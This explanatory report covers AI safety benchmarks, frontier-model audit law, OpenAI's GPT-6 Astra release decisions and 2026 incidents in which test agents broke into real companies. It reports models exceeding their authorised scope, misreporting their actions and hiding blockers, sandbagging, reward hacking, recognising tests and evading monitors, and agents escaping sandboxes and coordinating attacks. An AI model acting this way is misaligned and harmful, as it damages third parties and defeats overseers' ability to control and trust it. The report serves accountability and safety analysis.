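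The judges also make mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues tuned them to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so they often flag acceptable ones. If they wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 500, a safe chatbot would appear to break the rules about 24 times in 12,000 and would miss the Excellent grade. The other grades are less affected because they compare the chatbot with a reference system marked by the same judges, but false alarms still push the ratio of the two failure rates towards 1. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would appear to fail about 3% of the time, and a reference with a true rate of 2% would appear to fail about 4% of the time. The chatbot would then get a Good, although it fails half as often as the reference.

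AILuminate also does not test whether advice is correct. In the specialised-advice category, a reply passes if the chatbot refuses or adds a disclaimer. The test uses only single-message prompts and excludes expert attackers. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment.

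MLCommons has drafted a separate test, called Jailbreak, of resistance to such attacks. It reports that none of the 39 systems it tested scored better under attack than in the ordinary safety test, and that none had a security grade above Good. The results are anonymous, so buyers can't use them to choose between products. MLCommons also cautions that the grader's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. It had planned a full version for early 2026, but in June its website still had the v0.5 draft, alongside v1.0 of the safety benchmark (MLCommons).

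MLCommons is fairly open about these limits. Its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* tells buyers not to rely on the benchmark alone when judging a vendor's safety claims. Even so, in February 2026 MLCommons announced plans, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, for a simple "risk label" for buyers. A label would make grades easier to compare, but also make it easier to overlook which hazards, language and version a grade covers.

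### Audits of frontier developers

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The audit requirement applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few kinds of model behaviour, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading the developer's control.

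From 2028 each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, including the capability thresholds it uses. It must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act and to assess its internal controls. The auditor's report must explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state and publish a redacted copy. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is only 0.6% of that revenue, so embarrassment over a bad report may deter violations more than the fine does.

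The auditor checks whether the developer follows a framework that the developer wrote. If the developer sets a threshold so high that no model reaches it, an auditor could still find that it had fully complied. Levi and colleagues mention no duty for the auditor to test a model. The Illinois audit resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit more than a benchmark in that it examines whether a company does what it has committed to do.

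Auditing a developer against its own framework can still be valuable. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let testers' warnings block a launch. If a developer includes such a commitment in its Illinois framework, an auditor can check the release records to see whether the developer kept it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as adding independent verification to rules that had relied on developers' own documents and reports.

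It is less clear who will do the audits, because auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and many of the people who have it work for the developers. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build that expertise. Rewind 93.5 reports that legislators amended the bill, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, to clarify auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of trade secrets.

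California's AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors. Buyers and regulators would be able to see who is offering audits, and the register could help to exclude firms that behaved badly. Registration alone wouldn't show that a firm can assess a frontier model.

The federal government opposed state laws like the one in Illinois. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that failed to appoint an auditor would break a public promise but pay no fine. It could still lead to outside audits before the Illinois duty begins. It also adds a board committee, and if that committee chooses the auditor, executives who want to release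 a model will have less influence over the choice.

### How much an auditor can see

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the developer lets the auditor examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send prompts and read the replies. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal activity, and train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two. The auditor may also have "outside-the-box" access to documents such as descriptions of the training data and the developer's own test results.

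These differences affect which tests are possible. Angell and colleagues' method for estimating rare failures alters a model's internal activity, so a black-box auditor can't use it. An auditor who wants to know whether staff ignored a warning before a launch needs emails and meeting notes rather than the model's weights.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The word "audited" could describe two weeks of sending prompts or a year inside the company, so a scale like this would let readers see how deep an audit went.

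Developers reasonably object to the higher levels because each outsider who can copy a model's weights is another person a thief could steal them from. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, though the developer then controls the equipment they use.

### The comparison with financial audit

Supporters of AI audits often point to company accounts, which investors trust partly because an outside accountant has checked them. The comparison works best for audit procedures. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and accountants have long experience sampling records, testing internal controls and documenting their findings.

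A financial auditor has accounting rules to check the accounts against. These specify, for instance, when a company may count a sale as revenue, so two competent auditors with the same records should arrive at similar figures. AI auditors have no equivalent rules for measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or for deciding how large a risk is acceptable. Until they do, they can report that a developer followed its own framework, but have little basis for saying that the framework was good enough.

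Evidence is also harder to confirm in an AI audit than in a financial one. A financial auditor can ask a client's bank whether the money is in the account, but an AI auditor has to get most of the evidence from the developer. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

Liability is another weak point. Investors can sue a US auditor over some false statements in accounts it approved, which gives the firm a reason to be careful. The Illinois fines that Levi and colleagues describe fall on the developer, and the law gives private citizens no right to sue. MLCommons provides its benchmark without a warranty, and users bear the risk. AIUC comes closest to having money at stake, because it sells insurance on the agents it certifies.

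Financial auditors have long had a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. US law limits this problem but has not solved it. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, and a public board inspects audit firms. Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor. Vendors also choose their own auditors under AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, where a firm known for strictness may lose business to a more lenient one.

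One alternative is the Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan, 2026), which the Pittsburgh testing company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It publishes safety tests of current models that Gray Swan pays for itself, with full control over what it reports. In an early test, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI engaged in reward hacking in 0.7% to 9.5% of cases, meaning they exploited flaws in how their work was scored instead of doing the task. Gray Swan publishes a policy on conflicts of interest, but it still sells private evaluations to AI developers and so has a commercial reason to please them. Public tests also can't show what happened inside a company before a launch, because that requires the developer's cooperation.

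A state could get both access and independence by choosing the auditors and paying them from a common fund. Auditors would have less reason to please the companies they examined. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the act, so it has a way to collect the money. The state would also need enough expertise to choose auditors well, and that may currently be harder to find than the funding.

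### One buyer, three documents

Suppose the retailer is considering an assistant from a vendor that builds on another company's language model. The vendor sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the underlying model's AILuminate grade and its own AIUC-1 audit report. On reading them, the retailer finds the following (the details are invented):

| Document | What the retailer can reasonably believe | What it finds in the details |
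|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor has a working process for assessing risks and approving changes | The scope covers the assistant; the certifier is accredited |
| AILuminate grade: Very Good | The model gave harmful replies at most half as often as the reference system | The test was in English, without the vendor's instructions |
| AIUC-1 report | Someone tested this agent for invented answers, unsafe actions and resistance to attack | The audit covered order queries, but the vendor added the refund tool afterwards |

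The certificate is the most reassuring of the three, because it covers the right product and the retailer will depend on the vendor to handle updates well. The AILuminate grade matters less, because the retailer's customers mostly ask about parcels and none of the benchmark's prompts test whether the assistant can read a returns policy. The AIUC-1 report would have been the most useful, but it leaves out the one function that can lose money.

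From 2028, the retailer may also be able to read an Illinois audit of the company that developed the underlying model. The audit would be relevant to concerns about how the developer handles biological weapons risks, but it would not cover refunds.

The retailer could therefore ask the vendor to include the refund tool in its next quarterly test and send the results. Meanwhile, the retailer could run its own 400 past requests through the assistant, and let the assistant answer questions about orders while staff continue to approve every refund.

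## OpenAI's 2026 release decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

The Illinois audits will check whether large AI developers follow their own frameworks for catastrophic risk. OpenAI has had such a framework since December 2023. In 2026 it applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, and released it in September with limits on its hacking abilities. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which too often went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of its work.

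### Review by capability threshold

Reviewers who use capability thresholds start from a severe harm, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity. They ask what a model would need to be able to do to make that harm much more likely, and set that level of ability as the threshold before any model reaches it. They then test each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add stronger safeguards or withhold the model.

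The retailer's assistant must score at least 80% to be released, whereas a model that scores highly on a hacking test in a threshold review needs extra controls. A model that deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, would fail the retailer's test but escape those controls.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up the development of better models. The framework has two levels, High and Critical:

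| Level | Example of the ability | When OpenAI must have safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High | Giving a novice meaningful help to cause severe biological harm | Before release |
| Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | During development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |

The Critical rule starts earlier because such a model could do damage from inside the company if someone stole it or if it acted outside its instructions during a test.

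The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. These must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, because this standard has no numerical threshold. By contrast, CDDO's table requires a public body's high-risk service to correctly refuse 95% of unsafe requests.

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as High capability before it had proof that the model met that threshold. In the *GPT-5* system card, it treated its reasoning model as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause biological harm. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, it treated three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in both cybersecurity and biology, but none reached Critical in cybersecurity.

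### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks that use them (zero-day exploits), at all levels of severity and without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

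OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability, which put the burden of proof on those who thought the model was safe. If it had waited for proof, it would have gone on training and testing Astra for weeks under controls designed for a weaker model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's network and tool access, and extended automatic monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also said it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

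In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both this incident and the evidence on Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. After the incident, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

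On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra Critical, a first for the company. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. But Astra might have seen information about those flaws in training, the same contamination problem that affects coding benchmarks. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public only between June and August 2026. These flaws were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

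Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

These examples come from one browser engine, one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" systems and every level of severity. OpenAI had to decide whether the results were close enough, and it chose the stricter label, Critical. This was probably the right choice, because OpenAI loses time and sales if that label is wrong, whereas wrongly choosing High would have put other people's systems at risk.

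### Safeguards and release

The Critical label allowed a release only if OpenAI showed that its safeguards were strong enough, and the company concluded on 1 September that they were.

OpenAI planned for two ways Astra could cause severe harm. The first is that someone uses the model to carry out an attack. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse such requests. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate programs also check conversations, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

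The model did not refuse the other 8.5% of those requests. If the separate checks blocked 95% of these (an invented figure), about 0.4% of all those requests would succeed. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, but they may not, since a request disguised well enough to get past the model could also get past the checking program.

In the second, the model itself takes a harmful action that nobody authorised. OpenAI tested for this with "honeypots", tempting targets that a model should leave alone. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and checked whether they would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. In tests that simulated the benchmark's environment, without production safeguards, Sol tried to do this 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also checked how models responded when an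 automatic reviewer rejected their actions, and Astra never tried to get round the reviewer.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited group of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security problems, but that OpenAI blocked advanced uses such as building exploits. OpenAI planned to give those abilities to a small group of testers first and then to more defenders.

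CDDO's canary release also starts with a small group, but it does so to find faults before they reach everyone. OpenAI restricted the cyber functions because some people might misuse them even if they worked perfectly.

The safeguards affect ordinary business customers too. OpenAI runs a monitor on every external use in which Astra operates tools. If the monitor flags a possible unauthorised action, a ChatGPT user may have to review the action before the model continues, but a task that runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI warns that this can happen in legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the retailer built its refund assistant on Astra, it would need a plan for tasks that stop after the assistant cancels an order but before it refunds the customer.

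That monitor partly relies on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI found had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that it could sandbag undetected when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. It also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The trade-press outlet Forkast reports that monitors that looked only at the model's actions worked better on Astra than on Sol.

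*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that some of the system card's claims about Astra's alignment, and about what Astra cannot do, go beyond the evidence. One of these is the claim about hidden messages. OpenAI words this fairly carefully in the overview, reporting only that it has seen no evidence of them. But it then infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which depends on OpenAI being able to detect any hidden messages.

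### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Astra before its release. In one set of tests, it gave models a cybersecurity task in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked systems outside the task. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often the models, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

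Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, an older model that AISI tested on a smaller set, never did. In some runs Astra went ahead even though its instructions explicitly excluded any target not on a list. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not specifically forbidden.

These figures seem to contradict OpenAI's own tests:

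| Test | What it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypots | Attempts on forbidden targets | 56% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work | More serious flags across 54,218 tasks | 73 | 34 |
| AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks | Completed supply-chain attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% |

One possible reason is that AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on both a model's tendency to attack and its skill. If Sol had tried in 30% of runs and succeeded in a fifth of those, it would have scored about 6%. Astra could have scored 29% by trying equally often and nearly always succeeding. In that case, Astra would be no more likely than Sol to try to break the rules, but its attempts would be more dangerous.

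Another possible reason is that OpenAI built its honeypots around an incident it already knew about. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the honeypot test relates to Astra's training and which alignment tests it had built after training. If training included similar situations, a score of 0% shows that OpenAI corrected a known fault, but it is weaker evidence of how Astra would respond to new temptations.

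The coding simulation is less artificial, and Astra still did some things there that a company would want to prevent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* lists some of the flagged cases. Astra used a credential it had found to read Slack messages, and altered a script to bypass a safeguard on live systems. It had fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials. Serious flags came up in 34 of 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, so a company running 1,000 similar tasks a day could expect about four a week.

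AISI's 29.2% figure comes from a setting in which an attack was tempting and possible, tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so it does not estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. AISI also cautioned that the model may have suspected the scenario was not real. But Astra still disobeyed its instructions, which matters to users who rely on written limits.

AISI also tests what models can do, and spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the model has to obtain an encrypted version of the system administrator's password. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*, describes the results. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, though much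 more slowly, while earlier OpenAI models never did. AISI had expected it to take at least a few months before any model succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which gives a 95% lower confidence limit of about 78% on its success rate (0.05^(1/12)). The network was smaller and simpler than a real company's and had no security staff watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards. Even so, the result supports OpenAI's decision to label GPT-6 Astra Critical.

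AISI, a government institute, has the expertise and independence for effective challenge, and its tests found a problem that OpenAI's honeypots did not. But it had no power to stop the release. OpenAI presumably knew of at least some of AISI's results when it released Astra, since the system card has a section on AISI's alignment tests, but it left them out of the seven points in its safety overview.

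### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the release after internal tests. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, adds that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and gave no new release date.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. OpenAI has not said publicly how often any of this happened or what standard the model had to meet.

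The new version was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", when a model gives up before finishing a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. For example, an agent that can't open a customer's file might ask for help or look for another way in. If developers reward it for finishing the job, they encourage it to look for another way in. OpenAI planned to investigate what caused the regression.

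This was a quality failure, because the new version did worse than the old one on behaviour that customers care about. A retailer would reject an assistant that issued refunds without approval and then misreported them, even if the assistant had no hacking ability. Jain's explanation also concerned what users would experience. In the reports of the decision, OpenAI does not attribute it to the model reaching a new capability threshold.

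It can still reasonably be called a catastrophic-risk finding. *Path to Astra* had named unauthorised action by the model as one of two routes to severe cyber harm, and had listed alignment among the safeguards against it. If GPT-6.1 Astra was about as good at hacking as its predecessor, its tendency to exceed its authority weakened one of the safeguards that had justified releasing a Critical model. The same tendency would be far less serious in a model that could only look up parcels.

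The finding therefore concerned both quality and safety, because the tests measured a fault in quality and the model's abilities determined how much harm that fault could do. Reviewers who treated scope as a matter of customer satisfaction might have accepted a small decline in exchange for more finished tasks. If they had measured only hacking ability, they would have found nothing new to object to, because GPT-6 Astra had already crossed the threshold.

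The decision also shows a change since April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. This time the head of safety systems objected, and the company held the model back. The decision was easier in some ways, because customers already had a strong product in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had just told the public about an incident during the training of a different model.

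### The releases after GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI continued the 6.1 series with another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and published its system card on 26 October as the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum includes the same kinds of tests as the original Astra card, including tests of whether the model respects an automatic reviewer and whether it deceives users.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The new model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and was the first OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement.

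OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which covers GPT-6.2 Astra's greater tendency to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder in the new version, or easier to tolerate in a model that stayed within its scope. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has not published comparable figures for the cancelled model.

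The card's summary, which thezvi quotes, also reports more signs that the model recognised tests and, in some tests, better evasion of monitoring. OpenAI saw the model's resistance to misuse decline during development and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Thezvi argues that alignment scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's are a bad sign when models are becoming more capable and better at spotting tests, because the same score then gives less assurance. The argument is persuasive for safeguards against unauthorised action, which have to withstand a more capable model with each release.

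Recognising a test can also distort a model's capability results. OpenAI's biological tests showed slight declines on the High-level tasks and small gains on the Critical ones. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. Thezvi suspects the model held back, though the evaluators may have measured different skills. Either way, a developer that relied only on OpenAI's tests would have less reason to prepare for the Critical threshold than one that relied on Sequitur's. OpenAI says it has begun preparing for that threshold.

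### Anthropic's thresholds and its policy on pausing

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 in the model's September 2026 system card as having reached one chemical and biological threshold but not the next, which concerns novel weapons. Treating the first threshold as reached brings extra safeguards, as OpenAI's High label does, and a developer can do so as a precaution, without proof. Judging that the model has not reached the second is harder to defend because it depends on showing that the model lacks an ability. A low score might mean only that the testers did not find the right way to elicit the ability, or that the model held back.

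The two companies' frameworks also depend on what a developer will do if it cannot make a model safe in time. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

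The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may not make anyone safer. If its rivals continue, the most capable models will come from developers with weaker safeguards, and the careful company will have less influence over the industry. But every leading developer can make this argument about the others. The condition also makes a pause least likely when the race is close and developers are most tempted to cut corners.

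### Developers as judges of their own models

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests, and decided both that Astra met the definition and that its safeguards were sufficient. The members of the Safety Advisory Group work for the company whose product they review. A bank's validators also work for the bank, but bank examiners can inspect their work and act on unsafe practices.

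The developers have a reasonable answer on the first two steps. They see a model months before anyone else, and in August OpenAI issued a public warning within days of getting new test results. A regulator would have struggled to act as quickly. In Astra's case, at least, self-assessment led to the stricter label, a delayed release and restrictions on a function that some customers would have paid for. OpenAI also had outside groups, including AISI and Apollo Research, test the model.

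This answer is weaker on the last step because outsiders have no written definition of "sufficiently". They do have one for hacking ability, and AISI's network test lets them partly compare a model's results with it. OpenAI first said that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, concluded 25 days later that the model's safeguards were sufficient, and released it two days after that. The work OpenAI describes was substantial, but nobody outside the company had to agree that it was enough.

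Competition also puts pressure on that judgement. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg. A company in that position has strong reasons to conclude that a model is ready, although the timing does not show that either event influenced the release.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

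Both companies reply that they are willing to slow down. OpenAI paused training in 2026, and Bloomberg notes that both had said it would make sense to pace development after a series of security incidents. According to the LessWrong commentary, such pauses may achieve little, because a short one will barely delay the next model if OpenAI can train most of a successor to Astra in about a week. A pause can still be useful if the company spends it fixing its safeguards, as OpenAI says it did in August when it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. Whether the repairs work then matters more than how long the pause lasts. In September, after those changes, another agent in training found a way onto the internet.

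## Harm done during pre-release testing in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also attacked real companies during tests. These incidents contradict the assumption behind release review that a system can't harm outsiders before it is approved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

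OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran without the usual safeguards because the company wanted to measure its models' full capabilities. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. A release review would never have examined the research model, and it would have judged Sol largely as a product with safeguards. OpenAI later found that its production setup and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task, so the versions under test were probably far more dangerous than anything on sale.

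OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, taken credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account on another company's service and an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

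Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six unpaid days investigating at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of them had impossible tasks. By OpenAI's count, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

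OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Under either explanation, the faulty questions distorted a score and also helped cause an attack on another company.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages from other agents. But OpenAI had chosen the tasks and allowed the long runs. Wijk and colleagues also found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, so taking part was normal for agents that had found the others.

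### The warnings and the delay

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the breach. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

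OpenAI had no clear rule for which behaviour must stop a test or who makes that decision. It has since begun writing rules for both. Its responders fixed the service that the agents had broken into, but someone also needed to ask why the agents were breaking into it during a test.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It cut off access on 13 July, according to Dubach, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, The Record reports. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. Two days later, an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that connected the two events. Anthropic's incidents, which came to light soon afterwards, had gone unnoticed for much longer:

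| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First known breach | 11 July | April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review of old tests |
| Developer identified its models' role | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer told those affected | 20 July | 27 July (it could not reach one of the three) |
| Developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Both companies disclosed within a week of identifying their models' role. Most of the delay came before that, while nobody at either company knew that a test had harmed anyone.

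### Tests run with an outside firm

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a model broke into the real systems of one of three organisations.

Each model's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using.

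In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. In a second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter more of the company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

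Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Both firms could also have read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. The instructions did not limit where Claude could look.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were in a simulation. That explains much of what they did, but Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after recognising the company was real. The newest model behaved best, though Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

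Meta disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet and hacked a company during a cybersecurity test. According to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*, Meta attributed this to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic, by contrast, said it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

### Approval before training and internal use

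Besides its two-week pause in training, OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. It also paused research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of these jobs were still waiting for more secure environments in mid-August. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It also temporarily halted training and made organisational changes, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

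OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. Under this rule, the unresolved alert on 27 June would probably have stopped the test. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

These measures apply to tests already running, but OpenAI also changed what must happen before a test starts. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covered released models and, only in some cases, models in internal use. On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. They describe safety cases as a goal to build towards, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

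By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one safety review before a model could move from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that frontier training should have no live internet access for now.

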